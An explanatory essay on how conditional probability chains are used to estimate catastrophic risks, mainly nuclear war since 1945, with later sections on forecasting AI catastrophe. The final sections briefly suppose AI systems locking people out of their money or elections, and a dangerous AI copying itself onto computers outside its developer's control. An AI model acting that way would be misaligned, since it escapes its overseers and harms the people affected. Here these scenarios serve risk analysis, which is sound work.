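# Conditional probability chains in catastrophic risk: how earlier events and decisions change later estimates

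## How a risk depends on the path taken

A conditional probability chain is a way of estimating how likely a catastrophe is by splitting the path to it into steps. The analyst gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies the probabilities. Researchers use such chains to assess the risk of nuclear war, pandemics that start in a laboratory, and disasters caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

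The method suits events that have never occurred, because nobody can count how often they happen. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published figures for threats such as human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. They point out that an unprecedented disaster can follow from a series of events that do have precedents. Several researchers have divided the risk of a pandemic from influenza experiments into two such events: a laboratory worker catches the virus, and then the safeguards meant to contain it fail. Both events are easier to estimate than the pandemic itself, but the numbers people put into the chain may still be badly wrong, even though the multiplication is exact. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier for the same risk, and their estimates differ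 from his by a factor of more than ten million.

### The two rules

An unconditional probability is the probability of an event averaged over all the ways things could go first. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has occurred. Mathematicians write it P(B|A), "the probability of B given A", and define it as a share:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

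The definition applies whenever A has some chance of happening. In a lecture for the MIT course *Probabilistic Systems Analysis and Applied Probability* (2013), John Tsitsiklis explains it through frequencies. He takes many runs of the same experiment, keeps only those in which A happened, and finds the fraction of them in which B happened too.

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). To bring in another event, C, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the definition again:

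P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is the multiplication rule. It follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, so it holds for any events, whether or not they are independent. Independence is the special case in which P(B|A) equals P(B), so learning that A happened does not change the estimate for B.

A milestone is a defined event on the way to the outcome, such as the outbreak of a war. A step is the move from one milestone to the next, and it has a conditional probability. A chain is a sequence of steps whose probabilities the analyst multiplies to get the probability of the whole sequence. A path is a particular order of events and decisions, and it can lead towards the outcome or away from it. The decades since 1945, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, are also a path.

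Most outcomes have more than one path leading to them, and a single chain covers only one. The law of total probability adds up the rest:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

The sum can include more than two scenarios, with one term for each, as long as the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. The result is the average of the risks in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is.

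### A worked example

Suppose two nuclear-armed rivals are in a border dispute. Let A be the event that they are at war when this year ends, and B the event that one of them uses a nuclear weapon against the other next year. Using invented figures, say A has a 20% chance. B has a 30% chance if A happens, and still has a 2% chance if A doesn't, because a new crisis could start next year.

There is a 20% chance of war and a 30% chance of nuclear use if war occurs, which contributes 20% × 30% = 6.0% to the total risk. The 80% chance of no war, with a 2% chance of nuclear use in that case, contributes another 80% × 2% = 1.6%. Today's estimate of the risk of nuclear use is therefore 7.6%.

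An analyst who forgot to condition on war and multiplied the 20% by the overall 7.6% would put the probability of the route through war at about 1.5%, a quarter of the correct figure. This is the most common way to misuse the multiplication rule, and the error compounds with more steps.

On the last day of the year, the forecaster learns whether the rivals are at war, and the estimate becomes 30% if they are or 2% if they are not. Either way, the earlier estimate of 7.6% is now wrong, even if the weapons are the same as they were in January and the forecaster made no mistake.

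### Why the revisions average out

The 7.6% estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 22.4 percentage points, to 30%, and an 80% chance of falling by 5.6 points, to 2%. Weighted by their chances, the rise and the fall each come to 4.48 points, so they cancel. They must cancel because, under the law of total probability, the 7.6% is the weighted average of the 30% and the 2%. A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, therefore expects the next revision to be zero on average. A forecaster who expects a net rise should raise the estimate now.

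A good forecaster can sometimes predict which way the next revision will go. In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, explained why it is a mistake to think otherwise. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise by one point, with a 1% chance that it will drop to zero. Likewise, the forecaster in the border dispute can give four-to-one odds that the estimate will fall.

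A risk estimate can also be more likely to rise than to fall, even when the danger will probably never materialise. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any such waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will see a sign saying so one mile down the river. Most likely there will be no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI follow this pattern. A person who expects advanced AI to arrive, and sees a small danger if it does, should expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches.

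The chance that a coherent estimate will ever grow by a factor of *x* is no greater than one in *x*. Going from 7.6% to 30% is nearly a fourfold increase, so the forecaster can give it at most about a 25% chance. At anything higher, the war branch alone would contribute more than the total of 7.6%. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks next year's news is quite likely to raise it to 10% holds inconsistent beliefs.

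Real forecasters do not quite manage this. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the averaging property into a test that works even when nobody knows the right probabilities. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p* × (1 − *p*), which is greatest when the probability *p* is 50%. For a coherent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty; in the border dispute, both are about 0.0125. They ran the test on more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. Overreacting to news and neglecting what was already known both produce this pattern, so there is reason for some suspicion when an estimate jumps after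 a dramatic event.

### Three ways an earlier event changes a later estimate

The averaging property limits what a forecaster can expect to learn, but people can still reduce the risk itself. Suppose that during the year the two rivals agree to store their warheads far from their missiles, and this cuts the chance of nuclear use in a war from 30% to 10%.

| Route to nuclear use | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
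|---|---|---|
| Through war | 20% × 30% = 6.0% | 20% × 10% = 2.0% |
| Without war | 80% × 2% = 1.6% | 80% × 2% = 1.6% |
| Total | 7.6% | 3.6% |

The agreement cuts today's risk by more than half, although it makes a difference only if war comes, which has a 20% chance. This assumes the agreement doesn't change that chance. If it made leaders bolder and the chance of war doubled to 40%, the total risk would be 5.2%, and much of the reduction would be lost.

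An earlier event can change the world or change only what people know about it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the two in the case of climate change. Efforts to cut emissions have kept them lower than they would otherwise have been, which has reduced the risk. Over the same years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That also lowered the estimated risk of extreme warming, but only because scientists had learned more about the climate's sensitivity, which had not itself changed.

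Tsitsiklis's lecture includes an example of pure discovery. An aircraft is overhead 5% of the time. A radar detects it 99% of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. A blip on the screen raises the probability of an aircraft from 5% to 34%, but has no effect on whether one is there.

An event that raises a later risk can look exactly like one that only reveals it. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, illustrated this with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for experiencing an event. The numbers here are added for illustration. Suppose half of all urns hold three red balls and one black, and the other half hold one red and three black. A person draws from an unknown urn and puts the ball back. The chance of red is 50% on the first draw. If that draw is red, the chance rises to 62.5% for the next, because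 the urn is now more likely to be a mostly red one. Now suppose instead that every urn starts with three red and three black, and the owner returns each red ball with two more red ones. After one red draw, the chance of another is five in eight, again 62.5%. Preventing the first red draw would keep the later risk down only in the second case, where the draw adds balls. This difference matters a great deal when people can choose whether the earlier event happens.

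Heckman studied why married women who had worked in the past were more likely to be working now. Among those past childbearing age, he found that work experience had an effect of its own, and that methods that dealt poorly with hidden differences between the women greatly exaggerated it. To separate the effect of experience from those differences, he needed the work histories of many women over time. For a global catastrophe we have only one history, so we have to separate the explanations largely by argument.

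An earlier event can also change who makes the next decision and what options they have. Heckman's account of how experience alters behaviour covers this, since it includes changes in the preferences and constraints that affect later choices. These changes deserve separate treatment here because so many steps towards a catastrophe are decisions. Ord observes that the companies building advanced AI came to need so much computing power that they grew dependent on large corporate partners, who wanted products quickly and more say over the agenda. The same technical warning might now go to different people. By Ord's account, the fastest vaccine development before Covid-19 took ten years, and in the pandemic several vaccines were ready within one. A government facing the next outbreak therefore has an option it could not have planned on before. In the border dispute, war might hand the decision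 to an emergency cabinet, or to officers in the field with authority to fire, and the 30% has to account for what they would do.

### When different numbers agree

Two analysts may estimate the risk of nuclear use between the rivals at 30% and 7.6% without disagreeing, if the first assumes that war has begun and the second starts from the world as it stands today.

Published estimates differ in this way. Carlsmith once put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that anyone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These imply a risk of about 8% if such systems are built. Both the 5% and the 8% express the same opinion, but the 8% assumes that the systems are built. After working out the conditional figure, Carlsmith changed his mind, because 8% seemed far too low for a world that contained such systems, which meant the 5% was too low as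 well.

Assumptions about how people will respond make an even larger difference. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) at one in six over the next century. That figure assumes a serious effort to reduce the danger; without one, Ord thought the risk would be about twice as high. Beard and colleagues think most estimates assume "business as usual", with people working to reduce a risk about as hard as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger because it leaves out future remedies. They add that an alarming estimate can prompt people to reduce the risk, so that the estimate turns out to be too high. A forecaster who gave the warhead agreement an even chance would have started at 5.6%, halfway between 7.6% and 3.6%, while agreeing with everyone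 else about war and weapons.

Matching totals can also hide a disagreement. Another forecaster might put the chance of war at 50% and the chance of nuclear use at 13.2% if there is a war and the same 2% if there isn't. The total is again 7.6%. If war breaks out, one forecaster's estimate rises to 30% and the other's to 13.2%, revealing a disagreement that was there from the start.

Asking for the conditional figures in advance would have exposed it sooner. In the blog post *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025), a forecaster at the prediction platform Metaculus, recommends doing this with experts. In the post's example, an expert first puts some outcome at 10%. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it, which together imply 13%. The gap shows that the first answer left something out. Two experts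 who have both done this can compare their answers piece by piece, and may find that they disagree about whether the related event will happen, how much it would matter, or whether it belongs in the calculation at all.

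## Nuclear weapons after 1945: what decades of non-use changed

According to Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), the scientifically trained British novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and hardly anyone thought this extravagant. No such war followed, and the American attack on Nagasaki in August 1945 remains the last use of a nuclear weapon in conflict, according to Morning Star's *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war* (2026).

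Snow's *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, apparently the address Schelling had in mind, contains a conditional forecast. Without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, Snow argued, the arms race would speed up, China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and within ten "some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty, and he counted accidents and acts of madness as well as deliberate attacks.

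Snow's condition was only partly met. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground, and China tested its first bomb a year later. This makes it hard to judge whether his forecast was right. Even so, his reasoning was incomplete. He appealed to the "statistical truth" that if enough states hold enough bombs, some will go off. That is correct for any constant risk above zero, given unlimited time, but it doesn't establish when. The hazard rate here is the probability of nuclear use in a given year if there has been none since Nagasaki. A constant hazard rate would have to be about 37% a year to make nuclear use 99% likely within ten years.

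### The choices behind the record

Schelling, an economist who had studied nuclear strategy since the 1950s, explained the decades of non-use through a series of decisions. The first came in Korea in 1950, when American and South Korean troops had retreated to a pocket around the port of Pusan. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington that year to ask President Truman not to use atomic bombs. A landing at Inchon relieved the troops at Pusan, and the United States did not use the bombs even after China entered the war. Truman already regarded their military use as virtually "taboo", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. But Schelling could not recall anyone in the American government worrying that using them again would prevent a tradition of non-use from forming.

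Minutes of the US National Security Council for 31 March 1953 record that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed completely that the taboo on using atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Eisenhower thought the weapons would be worth using in Korea if they brought a substantial victory. But Dulles admitted that world opinion ruled out using them for the time being, and Eisenhower worried about America's allies, who expected to be the battleground in any atomic war with the Soviet Union. Later that year, according to minutes published by the State Department, Dulles reported that Britain and France were stubbornly resisting any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the fighting in Korea resumed.

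In October 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Schelling thought this was more rhetoric than fact, and *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) supports him. The State Department understood the sentence as permission for the military to make plans. In its view, the president would decide in each case whether to use the weapons, after considering whether that would widen the war or lose allies.

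Dulles also seems to have understood that one small use could make later ones easier. In 1954, he and Admiral Radford, the head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, whose history Schelling relied on, suggested that they were partly hoping to make the bombs internationally acceptable.

The next opportunity to use nuclear weapons was at Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason why nuclear weapons shouldn't be used on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thought that Quemoy may have looked ideal to Dulles, because the United States could have defended it by firing small weapons at troops on the water, with no civilians nearby. China never launched the invasion that would have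 created this opportunity. Schelling added that if China had conquered Taiwan and the United States had not used its nuclear weapons, the taboo would have become far stronger.

American policy reversed under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, as Defence Secretary Robert McNamara pressed NATO to build up its conventional forces and depend less on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs. Both sides were developing the ability to fight without nuclear weapons, which would give leaders in a later crisis options that their predecessors lacked.

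Some people opposed certain weapons because of what their use might lead to. The neutron bomb, for example, was a small nuclear weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents argued that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use a larger bomb, and that using it would lead to the use of larger ones.

By September 1964, the years since nuclear weapons were last used had become a reason not to use them again. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," Johnson told a crowd in Detroit, and he said that deciding to do so now would be a political decision "of the highest order". Schelling was struck by the number of years, which Johnson was treating as an investment that a single use would throw away.

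Later wars added to the record of non-use, and *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes several of them. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, according to later testimony, Israel's defence minister proposed a nuclear demonstration over an unoccupied site and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. In 1982 Britain sent two aircraft carriers to the Falklands with nuclear depth charges aboard, because unloading them would have delayed the fleet. It returned the weapons to England after losing several ships. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was losing a humiliating war in Afghanistan, but Schelling never heard anyone discuss whether it might use nuclear weapons there.

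Schelling pointed out that all his cases concerned possible use against a country without nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains restraint less well in Afghanistan or the Falklands. Korea is a less clear case because, although North Korea and China had no bomb, the Soviet Union did, and the allies' fear of a Soviet attack troubled Eisenhower.

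### If someone had broken the tradition

Schelling asked whether the tradition of not using nuclear weapons could have recovered after a break. If Truman had used them against the Chinese in Korea, would nineteen years of non-use have impressed Nixon in 1970 as much as nineteen years had impressed Johnson in 1964? If Nixon had used them in Vietnam, would the Soviet Union have refrained from using them in Afghanistan, Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands, or Israel against the Egyptian troops who crossed the Suez Canal in 1973?

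These questions concern pairs of conditional probabilities, such as P(use in 1973 | use in Korea) and P(use in 1973 | no use in Korea). History supplies evidence only about the second. Schelling said we do not know what would have happened after an earlier use, and he gave two possibilities. The horror of Hiroshima might have been repeated, leaving an even stronger aversion. Or the weapons might have proved effective, perhaps even saving lives on both sides, and later leaders would have found them easier to use. He thought much might have depended on how carefully the first user kept to military targets.

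The use of other weapons has been followed by renewed restraint in some cases and escalation in others. European armies used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War but did not use it on Europe's battlefields in the Second. Restraint on bombing cities broke down early in the Second World War, and each side's raids made further raids easier to order.

### Two models of 81 quiet years

A fixed-hazard model assumes that the hazard rate has been the same every year since 1945 but was unknown at the start. Under this assumption, the years without nuclear use gradually showed that the rate was low. A forecaster can describe the initial uncertainty with a Beta distribution. Beta(1,9) is equivalent to starting with an imaginary record of one year with nuclear use and nine without, so the expected hazard rate is 1/10, or 10% a year. Each real year without nuclear use adds one to the second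 number. After 81 such years, the distribution is Beta(1,90) and the expected rate is 1/91, or about 1.1% a year.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined several estimates and also arrived at 1.1% a year for nuclear war, but the match depends heavily on the choice of starting point. A forecaster who began with Beta(10,90) would also have expected 10% a year, but with ten times as much imaginary evidence behind it. After the same 81 years, that forecaster's estimate would be 10/181, or about 5.5%.

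The record fits the looser starting point, Beta(1,9), better. It implied a 10% chance of 81 years without nuclear use, while Beta(10,90) implied only a 0.2% chance. Someone who gave the two equal weight in 1945 should now consider Beta(1,9) about 49 times as likely as Beta(10,90).

In the restraint model, the hazard rate fell because each year of non-use made the next use harder to order. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) works out the mathematics of a risk that shrinks by a constant proportion every year. A risk that starts at 10% and loses 2.7% of its value each year also reaches 1.1% after 81 years. The two models correspond to the two kinds of urn in Heckman's illustration, with years of non-use in place of coloured balls. A year of non-use lowers the risk in the restraint model, but only provides evidence about it in the fixed-hazard model.

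The years without nuclear use provide little evidence for choosing between the models. The record had about a 3% chance under this version of the restraint model, compared with 10% under the looser fixed-hazard version, and starting the decline from 5.5% instead of 10% would remove the difference. But the long-run forecasts are quite different. Avenhaus and colleagues showed that war eventually becomes certain with no yearly reduction, while its total probability stays below one with a constant reduction. In the example here, the chance that anyone ever uses a nuclear weapon again is about one in three. If the yearly reduction shrinks at a constant rate, however, war again becomes certain eventually.

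Schelling wondered in 2005 whether the world could get through another half dozen decades without another use of nuclear weapons. The table gives each model's estimate for the next 60 years and its estimate of the yearly risk after one new use.

| Model | Risk next year | Chance of no use in 60 years | Yearly risk after one new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hazard, starting from Beta(1,9) | 1.1% | 60% | 2.2% |
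| Fixed hazard, starting from Beta(10,90) | 5.5% | 5% | 6.0% |
| Restraint lowers the hazard | 1.1% | 72% | Could return to 10%, or fall below 1.1% |

In the fixed-hazard model, a year with nuclear use changes Beta(1,90) to Beta(2,90). The expected rate rises to 2/92, or about 2.2%, which is about double the earlier rate but still low because there have been so many years without use. In the restraint model, the same event could destroy whatever had been keeping the risk down. If the tradition of non-use vanished completely, the risk would return to its initial 10%. If horror at the event renewed the taboo, which is Schelling's first possibility, the risk would fall. The years without nuclear use can't show which outcome is more likely.

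The history of decisions about nuclear weapons gives some support to the idea that the risk of nuclear war has fallen over time. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, describes how the mathematician John von Neumann concluded from game theory that the United States should attack the Soviet Union at once. Many people in and around the government agreed that America should strike first, but they lost the argument repeatedly between the late 1940s and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The risk was probably higher when presidents seriously considered such attacks than during the war in Afghanistan, when nobody mentioned using nuclear weapons.

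Even so, the hazard may have fallen for reasons other than the years of non-use. Soviet forces grew until an American first strike would have been suicidal, and by Schelling's account the United States learned only in 1961 how securely it had to guard its own warheads. If changes like these caused most of the decline, breaking the tradition of non-use would not return the hazard to 10%.

### Luck

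Schelling called the decades without nuclear use a stunning achievement "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune". How much luck was needed depends on the annual risk. If that risk were a constant 1%, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use would be 44%, so the record would not require unusual luck. The chance falls to about 8% at a 3% annual risk and to roughly one in 5,000 at 10%, where luck becomes a poor explanation.

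Even under the fixed-hazard model, the world may have been moderately lucky. A forecaster who started from Beta(1,9) should still assign about a 16% chance to a true rate above 2% a year. The danger may also have been concentrated in a few weeks, such as those of October 1962. If so, the world has been through a handful of dangerous periods rather than 81 equally risky years, and the quiet years between them are much weaker evidence about what would happen in the next crisis.

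### Incidents that went part of the way

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who also studies nuclear risk, compared each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss that comes up heads if deterrence fails completely. When he wrote, the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of heads. His solution was to study the occasions when deterrence partly failed.

Baum and colleagues built their model to use such evidence. They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and they divide the ways it could start into two branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first because of some other threat. In the other, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two:

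rate of war = (rate of threats × P(first strike | threat)) + (rate of false beliefs × P(launch | false belief))

The first branch has six scenarios, because a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting can each escalate on purpose or against everyone's wishes. The second has eight. Four start with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four start with a false alarm. The researchers matched 60 historical incidents to these 14 scenarios. Only one of the incidents, the Second World War, ended in nuclear use.

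Baum and colleagues did not calculate a probability, because incidents that stop early are informative mainly about the early steps. They describe Hellman's 2008 model of a superpower crisis, which shows the difficulty. From the historical record, Hellman estimated that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at a rate of 0.06 a year and that a third of them lead to one. No crisis on record has led to nuclear use, and no nuclear use in a crisis has grown into full-scale war, so he let each of those probabilities range from 10% to 50%. This gives an annual probability of about 0.02% to 0.5%, and the 25-fold range comes entirely from the two steps that have never happened. The estimates for the early steps are also uncertain, since Hellman had only three starting events, and Baum and colleagues note that history could easily have produced one or five.

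Finding more near misses can have little effect on the estimated annual probability of nuclear use, because each one is also a crisis that ended without it. Suppose the world has had ten dangerous crises in 81 years, about 0.12 a year, and none led to nuclear use. A forecaster who began by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible would now estimate the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use at one in 12. Multiplying this by the yearly rate of crises gives about 1.0% a year. With sixty crises, the rate is six times higher, but the chance that any one of them ends in nuclear use falls to one in 62, so the annual estimate rises only to 1.2%.

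The reason each incident stopped matters more, and the evidence for it is often disputed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American crews dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down and the submarine never came close to firing. The first account implies that avoiding a launch depended on who happened to be aboard, while the second suggests that there were more obstacles to a launch.

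Experts disagree just as widely about the whole list of incidents. Baum and colleagues cite one study whose authors think many incidents came quite close to nuclear war and another whose author thinks none has since 1945. Assessments of recent events also differ. Some media reports suggested that Russian leaders made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024, but the Nautilus Institute's *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* treats most of them as frightening talk or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of nuclear forces.

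A false alarm that ends harmlessly in a calm year is also a poor guide to how the same alarm would end in a crisis. Baum and colleagues point out that tension makes threats and some kinds of false alarm more frequent, and makes leaders more likely to act on either. An analyst who averages over calm and tense years will miss both effects.

### Looking back as a survivor

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also unreliable evidence of safety, because a sufficiently large nuclear war would leave few people, or none, to study it. Anyone who looks back will therefore find no such war, however dangerous the period was. Baum and colleagues think this is a reason to put the risk higher than the historical frequency suggests.

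How much higher depends on how deadly a nuclear use would have been. If the chance of nuclear use had been 10% every year since 1945, only about one in 5,000 possible histories would reach 2026 without any. If every use caused human extinction, all the survivors would live in those histories. They would all see a clean record, so the record would be no evidence that the risk was low.

If only one nuclear attack in ten caused extinction, about one in 2,250 histories with survivors would contain no nuclear attacks after 1945. That proportion is higher than one in 5,000, but still low enough that the absence of attacks is strong evidence against a 10% hazard.

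The nuclear uses that leaders considered, such as bombing a beachhead or staging a demonstration over empty ground, would have left almost everyone alive unless they escalated. Survivorship bias therefore has little effect on estimates of first use. It matters much more for estimates of extinction, because survivors would find no past example however high the risk had been. An analyst can still use the historical record to estimate the chance of first use, but needs other evidence to estimate the chance that first use leads to extinction.

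### Doubts about the taboo

The restraint model depends on an inhibition that affects what leaders do. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who developed the idea of the "nuclear taboo", used the term for a prohibition so absolute that people do not think of breaking it. Schwartz (2024) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* that no prohibition that strong exists. In his survey experiments in the United States and India, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear strikes in situations such as a war with Iran, even when a foreign country carried them out.

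None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons, and the questions stressed the military benefits. Many respondents still objected, and Schwartz accepts this as evidence of a norm, though a weaker one. Foreign Policy's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* reports that research in France, Britain and Israel has also challenged the taboo, and it raises similar doubts about China.

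However, the public does not order nuclear strikes, and the archives support the taboo more strongly. Declassified papers show that social norms as well as military considerations restrained American presidents from Truman onwards, according to History News Network's *Cold War U.S. Commanders-in-Chief Repeatedly Expressed Aversion to Going Nuclear*. The minutes from 1953 are especially good evidence because Eisenhower and Dulles felt constrained by a taboo they wanted to abolish.

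But they were constrained largely by other people's reactions. The State Department's memorandum also dealt with consequences, such as a wider war and the loss of allies, and did not mention right and wrong. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes a debate of about fifteen years over attitudes to nuclear weapons, in which "taboo" and "tradition" are the rival terms. The choice of term matters for a forecast because leaders who abstain for fear of the consequences may change their minds when those consequences become less severe, while leaders who never consider using nuclear weapons will not weigh the consequences at all.

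Some analysts believe the inhibition is already fading. *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, blames explicit nuclear threats by world leaders. It also notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The fixed-hazard model takes no account of these developments, so after one more year without nuclear use the looser estimate will still drop from 1/91 to 1/92. If restraint lowered the risk, weakening restraint can raise it even as the number of years without use grows.

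### What carries over to other technologies

A tradition of non-use needs a clear line. A nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't, and everyone can tell which, so people can count the years since the last one. Schelling found the same all-or-nothing quality in poison gas and national borders. During the Korean War, Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched down at North Korean airstrips on their way to bomb American targets, to respect an unwritten rule that the raids had to come from North Korea.

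A similar tradition of non-use could develop around other technologies with a line like this, and the earliest decisions about them would then deserve special care, as decisions about nuclear weapons did in Korea. But keeping the line clear can also mean giving up peaceful uses. Opponents of nuclear explosions rejected using them to dig canals and harbours, and in the 1970s American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed a scheme to generate clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. When millions of people already use a technology every day, it is too late to refuse its first use, and few would give up its benefits to protect a symbolic boundary.

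The inhibition may not extend to new owners either. Schelling hoped that India and Pakistan would share it, or would at least fear retaliation, but he warned that a military emergency might tempt one of them to experiment with limited use of the weapons, and that there was no precedent for what would follow. If a technology spreads to companies and individuals, many more owners would need to be persuaded to show the same restraint.

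The long record of nuclear non-use also doesn't carry over to newer technologies. Starting from a Beta(1,9) prior, five years without a catastrophe lower the expected annual hazard only from 10% to 6.7%. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and when a technology changes quickly, even those five years may reflect a different danger from the one ahead.

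## Choosing the outcome, the milestones and the alternative routes

Before estimating any probabilities, an analyst has to decide which outcome the chain leads to, which milestones it includes, and what other routes could lead to the same outcome. If the analysis leaves out many of those routes, its overall estimate will be unreliable even if each probability is estimated carefully.

### Fixing the outcome and the time window

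In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, spent eight weeks trying to find out why two groups disagreed about AI. The concerned group had eleven experts. The sceptical group had two experts and nine superforecasters, generalists chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments. By the end, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

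The institute also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because both the outcome and the window changed, the figures don't show which mattered more, but timing clearly played a part. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

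The word "catastrophe" can also cover different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent ones: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it, perhaps while living in comfort. An estimate for extinction alone leaves out the other two.

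Permanence is also hard to test, because nobody can observe by 2100 that a recovery will never come. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that an analyst who measures failure to recover by some date report the result as failure to recover by that date.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI milestones, uses a checkable outcome: the world's population falls below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a direct or proximate cause. It counts disasters that would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the preceding year. The definition might therefore exclude a disaster caused by a pathogen that an AI system helped to design three years before someone released it.

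### A test for each milestone

Each milestone also needs a definition specific enough to check. One expert in the study proposed a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives and the authorities respond feebly. The question writers turned this into five tests, and meeting any one of them by 2030 would count. In one test, AI systems block at least 1% of a country's people from accessing a non-trivial part of their money for a year or more. In another, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.

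Precise tests reduce the chance of later arguments about whether the milestone happened, but they can fail to capture the original idea. British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over possible financial crime, more than one for every hundred residents. An overly strict automated fraud check that held people's money for a year could meet the test without anything resembling a loss of control over AI. The final wording also left out the feeble response, which may have been the most worrying part of the expert's scenario.

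The same milestone can raise some people's risk estimates and lower others'. One question was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2070, a system with broad human-like abilities that reliably does what its developers intend. The answer would be yes if every AGI were misaligned, but also if nobody had built one. On average, learning that the answer was yes would multiply the experts' estimates of extinction risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were picturing a world without AGI. Separate milestones for whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned would have avoided the ambiguity.

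### Required and optional steps

A step is required if the outcome cannot happen without it, and optional otherwise. In the border dispute between the two nuclear-armed rivals, war was an optional step because a new crisis could lead to nuclear use without it.

A dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe after copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control, or while still on its developer's servers, through people who act on its output. Suppose, for illustration, that copying has a 10% chance, and that catastrophe has a 20% chance if copying occurs and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The first route contributes 10% × 20% = 2% and the second contributes 90% × 3% = 2.7%, for a total of 4.7%. An analyst who assumed that catastrophe required copying would estimate only 2%.

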